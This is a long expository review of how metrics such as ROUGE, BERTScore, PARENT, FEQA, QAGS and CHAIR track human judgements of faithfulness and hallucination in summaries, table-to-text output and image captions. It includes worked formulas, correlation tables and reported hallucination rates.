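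Researchers built CNN/DailyMail for question answering, and others later joined each article's highlights into a summary. One of these summaries reads, in full, "Bachelorette spoiler alert." Kryściński and colleagues found noise such as links to other articles and leftover HTML in about 4% of the test set's examples.

Guo and colleagues tried to repair three datasets by removing the examples that automatic checkers scored lowest, which left 53% to 58% of each. Systems trained on the smaller sets mostly got better factual-consistency scores. However, those scores came from the same checkers used to filter the training data, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human evaluation to confirm the improvement.

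### PARENT

Researchers who generate text from tables had already encountered this problem. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) studied WikiBio, a dataset that pairs tables of biographical facts with sentences from Wikipedia. Crowd workers judged, by majority vote of three, that 62% of the references contained information that was not in the table. In paired comparisons, workers also preferred the best system's sentences to the references.

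Their example is a table about the drummer Michael Dahlquist. The reference gives his dates and says that he "was a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm", but the table mentions no band. Three invented outputs repeat the dates and continue differently:

| Output ends | PARENT | ROUGE | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "was a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| "was a drummer" | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
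| "was a drummer from Seattle, Washington" | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

BLEU ranks the fabrication first, and ROUGE ranks it above the most informative correct sentence. PARENT, which Dhingra and colleagues proposed, ranks them correctly because it uses the table as well as the reference.

It first estimates how well the table supports each n-gram $g$. In the simplest version, this support, $w(g)$, is the share of the n-gram's words that occur anywhere in the table. Let $q(g)$ be the share of the n-gram's occurrences in the output that the reference can match, with clipping as in BLEU. The precision is

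$$E_p^n = \frac{\sum_g c_{\text{out}}(g)\,\big[\,q(g) + (1-q(g))\,w(g)\,\big]}{\sum_g c_{\text{out}}(g)}$$

An n-gram therefore gets full credit if it is in the reference. Otherwise, its credit depends on how well the table supports it. "Washington" is missing from the reference but is in the table, so it counts as correct. "Grateful" and "Dead" are in neither, so they get no credit.

Recall against the reference weights each n-gram by its support in the table:

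$$E_r^n = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(c_{\text{out}}(g),\,c_{\text{ref}}(g)\big)\,w(g)}{\sum_g c_{\text{ref}}(g)\,w(g)}$$

"Silkworm" has a weight of zero, so leaving it out doesn't lower a system's score. PARENT combines this recall with a second one, which measures how much of the table the output covers, and then computes an F-score from precision and the combined recall.

To test PARENT, Dhingra and colleagues collected 8,800 paired comparisons of sentences about 1,100 tables. Workers chose the better sentence on naturalness, faithfulness and informativeness together, so the results reflect overall quality rather than faithfulness alone. Across four kinds of system, PARENT's correlation with the workers' preferences was 0.91, against 0.55 for BLEU and 0.52 for ROUGE. Across 13 settings of a single system, the correlation was 0.76 for PARENT, 0.41 for BLEU and −0.59 for ROUGE, so tuning that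 system by ROUGE would probably have made it worse.

Cleaner references alone would not have fixed BLEU. When Dhingra and colleagues kept only examples whose references the table fully supported, BLEU's correlation with human judgements across the 13 settings was lowest. Those references tended to omit much of the table, so systems that correctly included more received lower BLEU scores.

PARENT was much weaker on single sentences. It matched workers' choice of the better of two sentences only about 60% of the time, against 56% for BLEU and 50% for guessing. The simple version also ignores which cell of the table a word comes from. Dahlquist was born in Seattle and died in Skokie, but "born in Skokie" earns the same precision as "born in Seattle" because both names are in the table. PARENT also gives full credit for words that appear in the reference but not in the table, on the assumption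 that a system is unlikely to invent a word like "Silkworm", the name of Dahlquist's band. That assumption was reasonable in 2019, but a large language model may well have the band's name in its training data.

### Summaries of clinical trials

In medicine, a wrong summary could affect treatment. In *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*, Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2020) trained five variants of BART to summarise groups of randomised trials. The references were the authors' conclusions from Cochrane reviews, which synthesise medical evidence. Without knowing which variant had written each summary, a physician rated the summaries for 100 reviews from the development set, the data held out for checking systems while they are being built. The last column counts summaries that scored above 3 out of 5 for factuality.

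| Variant | ROUGE-L, development set | ROUGE-L, test set | Rated factual, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra medical training | 0.264 | 0.265 | 40 |
| Extra training on trial reports | 0.263 | 0.269 | 34 |
| The same, with key passages tagged | 0.268 | 0.266 | 54 |
| The same, with large, reliable trials first | 0.267 | 0.267 | 46 |
| The same, with both changes | 0.265 | 0.265 | 47 |

The ROUGE-L scores on the development set happen to rank the variants in nearly the same order as the physician did. But those scores differ by at most 0.005, and on the test set the variant the physician had rated least factual scored highest. Individual summaries with higher ROUGE-L tended to have slightly higher factuality ratings, but the relation was not statistically significant ($p \approx 0.18$).

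"Factuality" here means agreement with the reference's conclusions. The physician did not compare the summaries with the trials, so the ratings do not directly measure faithfulness to the source or truth. They do show that ROUGE-L can miss large differences in what a summary concludes, even when ROUGE-L and the ratings both use the reference as the standard.

### Hallucinations that are true

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, agree with Maynez and colleagues that true additions can help readers. In their example, the article mentions only "Mr Juncker", while the summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker".

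Annotators labelled 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 summaries that BART wrote of XSum articles. The article supported 1,921 of these, and another 55 misused something from it. The other 862 came from outside the article. About half of those (441) were true, and the remaining 421 were either false or impossible to verify.

Maynez and colleagues had reported that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Their study and the one by Cao and colleagues looked at different systems and also counted differently. Maynez and colleagues counted a hallucinated summary as true only if all three annotators judged all of it factual, so a summary with one wrong name would not count, however many of its additions were correct. Cao and colleagues judged each name or number separately. Both results can be right, but neither is a general rate at which hallucinations are true.

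Whether a true addition is welcome depends on the reader. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* describes summaries of calls about heart attack patients. A model inferred hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease, from a patient's confusion and history of cirrhosis, and listed it as a diagnosis. The raters did not report such inferences as inaccurate, but they labelled them hallucinations because nobody had stated them on the call. That seems the right standard for a record of a conversation, since the receiving doctor needs to know what the first doctor diagnosed. Adding Juncker's job title to a news summary is less risky for the reader.

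### The limits of annotation

Human labels are the best evidence in these studies, but the results depend on how hallucinations are counted. Maynez and colleagues passed 1,869 of the 2,000 system summaries to their second round as hallucinated, apparently because one annotator's mark was enough. By that rule, the hallucination rate would be 93%, compared with 77% when all three annotators had to agree. The results also depend on whether summaries or words are counted. Slightly fewer of PTGen's summaries than BERTS2S's contained an extrinsic hallucination, but annotators marked 12,075 words as extrinsic in PTGen's summaries and only 9,302 in BERTS2S's.

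Agreement between annotators also varied widely:

- Cao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 for labelling single names and numbers.
- Maynez and colleagues' annotators reached 0.67 to 0.73 when classifying words.
- Dhingra and colleagues' workers reached only 0.30 on whether a table supported a whole reference.
- In the clinical-trial study, the hired physician and a physician on the research team reached 0.54 on a pilot set but only 0.04 on a later sample, where the second physician's scores averaged 1.62 points higher.

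Wallace and colleagues reviewed the larger disagreements and judged most reasonable. In a typical case, the reference called the evidence unreliable but hinted at a benefit, and the summary left out the hint. Annotators seem to agree more when the questions are narrower. In *ReLay* (2026), three medical annotators checked 77 individual claims against the abstracts of medical papers, and each pair agreed on 86% to 90% of the claims, not corrected for chance.

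By definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but annotators who give a longer summary a single label may still call it faithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested this by having five language models judge every sentence separately. They then compared each summary's existing label with its lowest sentence score, which follows the strict definition, and with the average of its sentence scores.

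On AggreFact-Other, a collection of summaries from outside CNN/DailyMail, the labels followed the average more closely for all five models. In 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, each of the five models flagged at least one sentence as unsupported, though not necessarily the same one. An annotator checked 28 sentences that all five had flagged and confirmed 22 as unfaithful. The pattern was weaker on two other benchmarks and strong on a fourth, HaluEval. However, *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatGPT as HaluEval's annotator, so that result is poor evidence about human annotators.

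This bias affects how researchers judge metrics. If annotators overlook isolated errors, a metric that also misses them will correlate better with the human labels than one that detects them. The problem mostly doesn't arise with XSum, because its summaries are one sentence long.

### Rates in newer systems

More recently, Ding and colleagues annotated 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries and put statements that need outside knowledge in a separate category. For example, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus wore a green jacket in 1963, and a summary says that he won the Masters. Readers would call this supported only if they knew that the Masters winner receives a green jacket.

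Annotators classed 6% of GPT-5's sentences as unfaithful, 3% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 32% of those from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. These rates depend heavily on how "unfaithful" is defined. A further 16% of GPT-5's sentences needed outside knowledge or had more than one reading, so its rate could be as high as 22% under a rule that counts everything the article does not support.

These figures are well below the 73% to 79% for the 2020 systems, but the difference does not measure progress on a single task, because the older systems had learned from references full of unsupported facts, while Ding and colleagues prompted the models to stick to the passage. The models they tested are no longer the newest.

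Hallucination rates also differ by task. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from clinical notes written by language models. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of those hallucinations serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or management.

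## How closely the scores follow human ratings of faithfulness

On XSum, Maynez and colleagues found that every similarity score had a correlation below 0.2 with faithfulness. Over the next two years, several groups made the same comparison on other data, often to show that their own metric did better. ROUGE and BERTScore, the baselines in these studies, mostly had low correlations. The new metrics did better in the papers that introduced them, but not always when other researchers tested them.

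### Checking a summary with questions

Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, built their metric, like the question-answering score that Maynez and colleagues tested, on comparing answers from the summary and the source. It has four steps:

1. A parser and a name recogniser pick out the noun phrases and names in a summary sentence. Each one serves as an answer.
2. A version of BART turns the sentence into a question for each answer. From "Sally was born in 1958", with the year masked, it should produce "When was Sally born?"
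3. A reading-comprehension model, BERT trained on question-answering data, looks for the answer in the source.
4. The two answers get an F1 score for the words they share. The average over all questions is the sentence's score.

In one example, the source names Ross Wallace and Steven Reid as footballers who could return from injury, while the summary names Dean Marney and Steven Reid. The answer to the question about the first player is "Ross Wallace" in the source but "Dean Marney" in the summary, so the question scores zero.

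Verbs are never used as answers, so a wrong verb can go undetected. For output A in the court example, "The court allowed the appeal on Monday", the answers would be "the court", "the appeal" and "Monday". A question like "What did the court allow on Monday?" reveals the error only if the reading-comprehension model finds no answer in the source. If the model returns "the appeal", the question gets full marks.

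To test FEQA, Durmus and colleagues collected summary sentences from several systems and left out any that copied a source sentence or part of one. Crowd workers first removed meaningless sentences, then judged whether the rest were faithful. On 748 sentences from CNN/DailyMail summaries, FEQA had a Pearson correlation of 0.32 with these judgments, while ROUGE-1 computed against the source had 0.12. On 286 sentences from XSum, the correlations were 0.26 for FEQA and −0.03 for ROUGE-1.

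Wang and colleagues developed a similar metric, QAGS, in the same year. Here the reading-comprehension model answers each question $Q$ twice, once from the source $X$ and once from the summary $Y$. The score is the expected similarity $D$ of the two answers:

$$\text{QAGS} = \mathbb{E}_{Q\sim p(Q\mid Y)}\big[D\big(p(A\mid Q,X),\,p(A\mid Q,Y)\big)\big]$$

QAGS generates questions about a summary, keeps the 20 most probable, and measures how many words the answers drawn from the summary share with those drawn from the source. Crowd workers judged the factual consistency of 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries from one system and 239 XSum summaries from BART, sentence by sentence. On CNN/DailyMail, QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 with their judgments, compared with 0.30 for the best word-overlap score. On XSum the correlations were 0.17 and 0.13, a difference within sampling error for so few summaries.

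The XSum ratings also use an unusual standard, because a summary could count as faithful if only the reference supported it. Workers struggled to spot errors when the articles lacked their first lines, which serve as the references, so Wang and colleagues restored those lines for both the workers and QAGS.

Both metrics still rely partly on word overlap, because they use it to compare answers. Wang and colleagues inspected 400 questions from XSum summaries and found that in 8% of cases both answers were right but worded too differently for the F1 score to match them. For example, when the question was where some mummified birds were found, the model answered "six separate catacombs" from the article and "ancient Egypt" from the summary, which scores zero. A larger problem was that the model answered 32.5% of the questions wrongly from the article.

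### SummEval and FRANK

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings of 16 systems' summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 for consistency with the article, relevance, coherence and fluency. The two groups' average ratings were almost uncorrelated. When one factually correct summary repeated words and phrases ("camera camera camera"), the experts marked it down for fluency and the crowd workers for consistency. The experts agreed well with one another only after a second round, in which they reviewed their larger disagreements and could see each other's scores.

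Fabbri and colleagues used the experts' ratings to test the metrics, with 11 references per article. In the first version of their paper, ROUGE-1 had a Pearson correlation of 0.36 with relevance but only 0.18 with consistency. BERTScore had 0.32 and 0.20. The share of a summary's words that came from the article had a correlation of 0.46 with consistency, higher than any of the metrics. This measure uses no reference and makes no attempt to represent meaning. It works because these systems rarely went wrong when they copied. (The published version reports correlations between system averages instead, and several of those are much higher.)

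Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, also recorded which of seven types of error each summary contained.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Predicate | The regulator rejected the vaccine |
| Entity | The regulator approved a COVID-19 vaccine |
| Circumstance | The approval came in 2014 |
| Coreference | "They say…", with nobody for "they" to refer to |
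| Discourse link | Scientists ran human trials first, then sequenced the virus's DNA |
| Out of article | China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine |
| Grammar | A sentence too garbled to have a clear meaning |

Crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test labelled 2,250 summaries from nine combinations of system and dataset. Their majority judgments agreed closely with an expert's on a small sample (a kappa of 0.86). The workers found at least one error in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries.

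Pooling summaries from different systems can make a metric look better than it is. Suppose that a metric gives 0.3 and 0.4 to two summaries from one system, and 0.7 and 0.8 to two from another. People rate the four summaries 0.4, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7. The pooled correlation is 0.81, yet within each system the metric prefers the worse summary. Pagnoni and colleagues therefore use *partial correlation*, which removes the differences between groups before comparing scores. With $M_i$ as the metric's score for summary $i$, $H_i$ as its human rating, and $g$ as its combination of system and dataset, this amounts to

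$$r_{\text{partial}} = \operatorname{corr}\big(M_i-\bar{M}_{g},\; H_i-\bar{H}_{g}\big)$$

In the invented example, the partial correlation is −1.

On the real data, the partial correlation was 0.00 for FEQA and 0.06 for QAGS. Pagnoni and colleagues plotted FEQA's scores against the ratings and found a clear trend over all the data but almost none within each system. FEQA's original correlation of 0.32 may also come partly from differences between systems, since Durmus and colleagues had pooled four CNN/DailyMail systems whose faithfulness ranged from 64% to 95%. ROUGE-1, computed against the reference, had a partial correlation of 0.14. BERTScore precision, computed against the article, had the highest at 0.27. FactCC, a classifier trained on artificially corrupted sentences, had 0.20.

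Pagnoni and colleagues also left out one group of errors at a time to see which ones each metric detected. The correlations for ROUGE-L and BERTScore came mainly from out-of-article and grammatical errors. ROUGE-L did worst on errors in predicates, entities and circumstances, where its correlation was negative. This group includes reversed rulings like output A, which are predicate errors.

### What the output is compared with

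Most of these studies changed the metric and the comparison text at the same time. *FFCI* (Koto, Baldwin and Lau, 2020) provides a cleaner test because it scores the same summaries against different texts. It uses the 2,000 XSum system summaries and human labels from Maynez and colleagues.

| Summary compared with | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore, standard settings |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.13 |
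| Whole article | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Closest article sentences | 0.36 | 0.18 |

These are Pearson correlations with faithfulness. "Closest" means the two article sentences with the highest ROUGE scores, or the three with the highest BERTScores. Changing the comparison text moved the ROUGE-1 correlation by 0.41. Switching between ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore, with the reference as the comparison text, moved the correlation by at most 0.13.

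Comparing a summary with the whole article works badly because the F1 formula penalises the difference in length. A 20-word summary that copies all its words from a 400-word article has a ROUGE-1 of $2\times20/(20+400)$, or about 0.10, while an equally faithful 40-word summary gets 0.18. The score then depends more on length than on faithfulness. Using only the closest sentences from the article largely removes this effect and suits the task, because one or two sentences are usually enough to support a claim.

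BERTScore did best, at 0.48, after Koto and colleagues searched 19 language models for the layer whose vectors gave the best results. But they searched and tested on the same summaries, so 0.48 is probably higher than this version would score elsewhere, and they acknowledge that the version needs testing on other datasets. The 0.36 for ROUGE-1 is less suspect, because they chose only the number of sentences, from three options.

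The table below compares the main studies. All figures are Pearson correlations with human ratings of faithfulness, and those from Pagnoni and colleagues are partial correlations.

| Study and dataset | Rated items | ROUGE-1, reference | ROUGE-1, source | BERTScore | Best purpose-built metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durmus and colleagues, CNN/DailyMail | 748 sentences | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.11 (source) | FEQA 0.32 |
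| The same, XSum | 286 sentences | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.10 (source) | FEQA 0.26 |
| Wang and colleagues, CNN/DailyMail | 235 summaries | 0.29 | – | 0.28 (reference) | QAGS 0.55 |
| The same, XSum | 239 summaries | 0.13 | – | 0.03 (reference) | QAGS 0.17 |
| Fabbri and colleagues, CNN/DailyMail | 1,600 summaries | 0.18 | – | 0.20 (reference) | – |
| Pagnoni and colleagues, CNN/DailyMail | 1,250 summaries | 0.12 | – | 0.35 (source) | FactCC 0.36 |
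| The same, XSum | 1,000 summaries | 0.15 | – | 0.18 (source) | FactCC 0.07 |
| Koto and colleagues, XSum | 2,000 summaries | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.18 (source) | QAGS 0.25 |

The tables in Durmus and colleagues' paper do not show the same advantage for the source, although the researchers write that on CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE correlated significantly less with faithfulness when computed against the reference than against the source. For ROUGE-1, the Pearson correlation was 0.153 against the reference and 0.120 against the source, while the Spearman correlation was 0.149 against the reference and 0.159 against the source. With 748 sentences, each figure has a standard error of about 0.04, so the data do not favour either text.

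Two features of their design may explain why comparing against the source did not help. First, they averaged ROUGE over all the source sentences, most of which are irrelevant to any given claim. This is at most part of the explanation, because using only the best match gave worse results. Second, they excluded copied sentences, which are nearly always faithful and score high against the source, so the test was harder for source-directed ROUGE than it would be on a system's full output.

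A metric that compares a summary with its source can also follow human ratings poorly if its underlying model is unsuited to the text. *ED-FAITH* (Huang, Celikyilmaz and Li, 2022) tested metrics on summaries of chat conversations. ROUGE-2 and BERTScore had Spearman correlations of 0.26 and 0.30 with human ratings of faithfulness. The source-to-output version of BARTScore, trained on news summaries, had a correlation of only 0.18. CTC, which estimates whether the source supports each token, had a correlation of 0.12, although it had reached 0.43 on CNN/DailyMail. Training BARTScore on summaries of conversations raised its correlation to 0.33.

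### Objects in image captions

Captioning researchers had already compared outputs with the source, which for them is an image. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, which counts the objects that a caption mentions but the image does not contain:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

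To compute CHAIR, a program maps the words of a caption to 80 kinds of object ("player" becomes "person") and checks them against a list for the image. The list combines objects that annotators outlined in the image with objects mentioned in the reference captions. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both because people leave out objects when they write captions, and the outlines cover some objects only under narrow names such as "dining table". CHAIR does not check other details, such as colours, actions or who is doing what.

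Their opening example is a picture of a woman on her phone. One system's caption said she was sitting on a bench, but the picture has no bench. Another system's caption mentioned only the woman and the phone. CIDEr, a standard captioning metric that counts n-grams shared with the reference captions and gives rare ones more weight, scored the caption with the bench at 0.87 and the correct one at 0.54.

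Metric scores often tracked faithfulness well when whole systems were compared. In Rohrbach and colleagues' figures for six captioning systems with ordinary training, CIDEr has a correlation of −0.91 with the hallucination rate, the share of captions with a hallucinated object, so higher scores went with less hallucination. They also tested versions of five of these systems trained to maximise CIDEr. CIDEr rose for all five, but the hallucination rate rose for three, stayed the same for one and fell for one. The largest change was in TopDown, where CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2 and the hallucination rate rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. With these versions included, the correlation weakens to −0.65.

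### Why correlations fall on abstractive summaries

Most metrics followed human ratings less closely on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.28 to 0.03 for BERTScore and from 0.55 to 0.17 for QAGS. In the study by Pagnoni and colleagues, it fell from 0.36 to 0.07 for FactCC. ROUGE-1 was an exception in the second study, with correlations of 0.12 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.15 on XSum, but both are so low that the difference means little.

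The wording of the summaries is the most likely cause. Durmus and colleagues found that, depending on the system, 7% to 23% of the three-word sequences in CNN/DailyMail summaries did not occur in the source, compared with 91% to 95% on XSum. A system that mostly copies introduces new phrases where it joins or alters sentences, and many of its errors occur there. Novelty no longer distinguishes faithful sentences from unfaithful ones when nearly every phrase is new. Pagnoni and colleagues also found that the most common errors were out-of-article errors on XSum, and entity and coreference errors on CNN/DailyMail.

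Lower agreement between annotators on XSum seems to explain only a small part of the decline in correlation. If the alphas from Wang and colleagues (0.51 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.34 for XSum) are fair estimates of one annotator's reliability, combining three annotators gives reliabilities of about 0.76 and 0.61. The highest possible correlation is the square root of the reliability, so this limit falls by about a tenth, from 0.87 to 0.78, while the correlation for QAGS fell by two thirds.

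Wang and colleagues used a different summarisation system for each dataset, so their comparison mixes the effect of the dataset with that of the system. Durmus and colleagues used some of the same systems on both datasets and still found that every metric they tested did worse on XSum, except BERTScore, which hardly changed.

### Entailment or question answering?

Maynez and colleagues found that entailment had the highest Spearman correlation with human ratings of faithfulness (0.43) and question answering had the lowest (0.04). Durmus and colleagues found the reverse, with 0.21 for their question-answering metric, FEQA, and −0.04 for their entailment model. The results differ even though both studies used the XSum dataset and tested some of the same kinds of summarisation system.

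The unit of rating cannot explain the gap of 0.25 between the two metrics. XSum summaries are one sentence long, so rating a sentence is the same as rating a summary. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap, because the standard error with 286 sentences is only about 0.06.

Differences between implementations explain much of the variation in these correlations. When Koto and colleagues ran their own version of QAGS on the data from Maynez and colleagues, its Spearman correlation was 0.27. The earlier figure of 0.04 came from the same summaries and labels, so it reflects one weak question-answering system and not the method in general. Entailment-based metrics vary just as much. On the same data, FactCC had a correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.43 for the entailment model that Maynez and colleagues used.

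Durmus and colleagues used an older entailment model, ESIM. They suggest that such models rely on shared words, and so accept unfaithful sentences that overlap heavily with the source. This explanation fits CNN/DailyMail better than XSum, where summaries overlap much less with their sources. Wang and colleagues report results on the 373 pairs of correct and incorrect summary sentences that Yuan and colleagues also used. ESIM ranked the correct sentence higher in 67.6% of pairs, compared with 64.1% for an entailment model built on BERT, so it is not simply a poor model.

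Sampling may explain some of the remaining difference between the two studies. Durmus and colleagues removed sentences that workers found meaningless, while Maynez and colleagues kept everything. Garbled sentences could be easy for an entailment model to reject, so removing them would exclude some of the cases it most easily gets right. Pagnoni and colleagues provide a partial check, because they annotated unfiltered XSum summaries from the same four systems as Maynez and colleagues. Two entailment-based metrics had Spearman correlations of 0.25 and 0.28, while QAGS and FEQA had 0.01 and 0.07. That supports Maynez and colleagues' ranking for unfiltered output. But the Pearson correlations of all four metrics were between −0.02 and 0.07, so this result depends on which statistic is used.

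Annotation quality is a weaker explanation. Koto and colleagues point out that Durmus and colleagues report no quality control, whereas Maynez and colleagues trained their annotators, but careless labels would normally pull all the correlations towards zero, not reverse their order. Settling the question would require running both entailment models and both question-answering systems on both sets of summaries. Until then, these two studies do not show that either approach is better in general.

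### Choosing between two outputs

*TRUE* (2022) argues that correlations, especially between system averages, are weak evidence of whether a metric can separate consistent from inconsistent texts one at a time. It instead uses AUROC to test metrics on 11 datasets from summarisation, dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrasing, with every metric comparing the output with the source. Large entailment models and question-based metrics both did significantly better than the others, and combining the two did better still. The quality of the models used therefore seems to matter more than the choice between the two approaches.

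A correlation can also be converted into a success rate. Suppose that scores and ratings follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$. If someone picks two outputs at random, the one with the higher score also has the higher rating with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.2 gives a success rate of 56%, and 0.4 gives 63%, compared with 50% by chance. A 75% success rate would require a correlation of 0.71.

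Choosing between two outputs is easier when one is faithful and the other is not. If half of all outputs are faithful, and the scores in each group are normally distributed with the same spread, a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.61, and a correlation of 0.4 corresponds to 0.73. Even at 0.4, the metric would score the unfaithful output higher in more than a quarter of such pairs. On the 373 pairs of summary sentences, each with one correct sentence, QAGS scored the correct sentence higher 72.1% of the time and FactCC did so 70.0% of the time.

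Weak metrics are more useful for selecting from many outputs. Under the same normal assumption, picking the highest-scoring of ten random outputs raises the expected human rating by about 1.54 standard deviations times the correlation. The gain is about 0.3 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.2 and 0.6 at 0.4. This is worthwhile over thousands of outputs, though many of the selected ones may still be unfaithful.

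These calculations may overstate how useful the metrics are for the most common practical task, choosing between two summaries of the same article. The studies generally compute correlations across many articles. Some articles are easier to summarise faithfully than others, and a metric can gain part of its correlation by giving higher scores to summaries of the easier articles. That part of the correlation doesn't help someone choose between two summaries of the same article.

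## Why some studies report strong correlations

In the published version of SummEval, ROUGE-3, which counts shared three-word sequences, has a correlation of 0.71 with experts' ratings of consistency across 17 summarisation systems. This is hard to reconcile with the weak correlations in the last section. Ernst, Shapira and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Examining Summarization Evaluation across Multiple Quality Criteria*, reprint SummEval's table of correlations and argue that many of the high ones are spurious.

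The 0.71 is a Kendall's tau, a statistic that compares two rankings pair by pair. If a metric and the human ratings put $P$ pairs of systems in the same order and $Q$ pairs in opposite orders, with no ties, then

$$\tau = \frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

The 17 systems form 136 pairs, and ROUGE-3 ranked 116 of them in the same order as the experts did. Each system's score is an average over 100 articles, so this result applies to whole systems, not single summaries.

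| Measure | Consistency | Relevance | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-3 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| BLEU | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| BERTScore precision | −0.19 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Share of three-word sequences not in the article | −0.57 | −0.13 | −0.35 | 0.03 |

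Some of these correlations are odd. ROUGE-1 correlates at 0.52 with fluency, even though shuffling a summary's words would not change its ROUGE-1 score. ROUGE-3 correlates twice as strongly with consistency as with relevance, although a comparison with reference summaries should mainly show whether a summary covers the right content. ROUGE-L, a metric from the same family, barely correlates with consistency.

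### Ratings that rise and fall together

Ernst and colleagues attribute the strong correlations to the tendency of systems that do well on one quality to do well on the others. Across the 17 systems, relevance ratings correlate at 0.41 with consistency, 0.61 with fluency and 0.69 with coherence. A metric that measured only relevance would therefore correlate with all four.

The rating instructions may have added to this. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, point out that SummEval's definition of consistency also asked annotators to consider whether a summary reproduces all facts accurately. Annotators could have taken this as a reason to mark down omissions, which are a matter of relevance.

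Ernst and colleagues first tested whether ROUGE-3 responds to factual errors. They replaced every person's name in one system's summaries with the name of someone else in the same article, so that Paul Merson's row with the footballer Andros Townsend became Roy Hodgson's. They then checked whether the system's score fell below that of any system that had originally scored significantly lower. They repeated this for each of the 17 systems, and only two fell that far.

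They also checked whether the altered systems should have ranked lower. For three of them, crowd workers compared altered summaries of 20 articles with unaltered ones from a system that ROUGE-3 had ranked at least six places lower. The workers judged the unaltered summary more consistent in 60%, 50% and 75% of cases. The 50% result is a tie, so this check gives only modest support to the claim that a reliable metric would have lowered the rank of nearly all the systems.

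In the second test, Ernst and colleagues held relevance fixed. They sorted all 1,700 summaries into five groups by relevance rating, computed each metric's correlation with consistency inside each group, and averaged the results. For metrics designed to measure relevance, the correlation changed by a median of 66% from its original value, and most changes were declines. When they held consistency fixed instead, the same metrics' correlation with relevance changed by a median of only 15%.

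For ROUGE-3 the change was 52%, so about half of its correlation with consistency apparently remained. A rough calculation suggests that relevance does not fully explain the correlation. If ROUGE-3 correlated with consistency only because both correlated with relevance, and the scores were normally distributed, the correlations of 0.35 and 0.41 would produce a tau of about 0.2 between ROUGE-3 and consistency, well below the observed 0.71.

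Copying may be another reason for the strong correlations. In the last row of the table, the share of new three-word sequences has a correlation of −0.57 with consistency, so the experts tended to give higher consistency ratings to systems that copied more. Ernst and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured quality, how far a summary departs from the article's wording, explains the results for measures of this kind.

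### Copying as the hidden variable

Copying alone can produce a correlation between overlap scores and faithfulness, as an invented example shows. In a set of 200 summaries, 100 copy their sources and are 90% faithful, while the other 100 rephrase and are 50% faithful. Within each group, the overlap score is unrelated to faithfulness.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| 100 summaries that copy | 90 | 10 |
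| 100 summaries that rephrase | 50 | 50 |

The correlation between belonging to the copying half and being faithful is

$$r = \frac{90\cdot 50 - 10\cdot 50}{\sqrt{100\cdot 100\cdot 140\cdot 60}} \approx 0.44$$

If an overlap score ranks every copied summary above every rephrased one but does not separate faithful from unfaithful summaries within either half, its correlation with faithfulness will be about 0.44. Its AUROC will be 0.74 over the whole set and 0.5 within each half. Fabbri and colleagues measured a similar correlation, 0.46, between consistency and the share of a summary's words that came from the article.

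If each half comes from a single system, the system-level correlation is exactly 1, because two points always lie on a line. If we replace the rephrasing system with one that rephrases just as freely but is 95% faithful, the correlation becomes −1, although the score works exactly as before.

Real systems show the same link between copying and faithfulness. When Durmus and colleagues introduced FEQA in 2020, they reported that outputs sharing fewer words with the source were more likely to be unfaithful. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) then examined how much metrics built to measure faithfulness depend on that link.

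*Coverage* and *density* both measure copying. Coverage is the share of a summary's words that also occur in the article, and density is the average length of the passages copied from it. On SummEval's human ratings of single summaries, density did about as well as DAE, a model trained to check whether the source supports each grammatical relation in a summary, and significantly better than FactCC. Both trained metrics correlated more strongly with density (Spearman 0.59 for FactCC and 0.76 for DAE) than with the human ratings (0.36 and 0.38).

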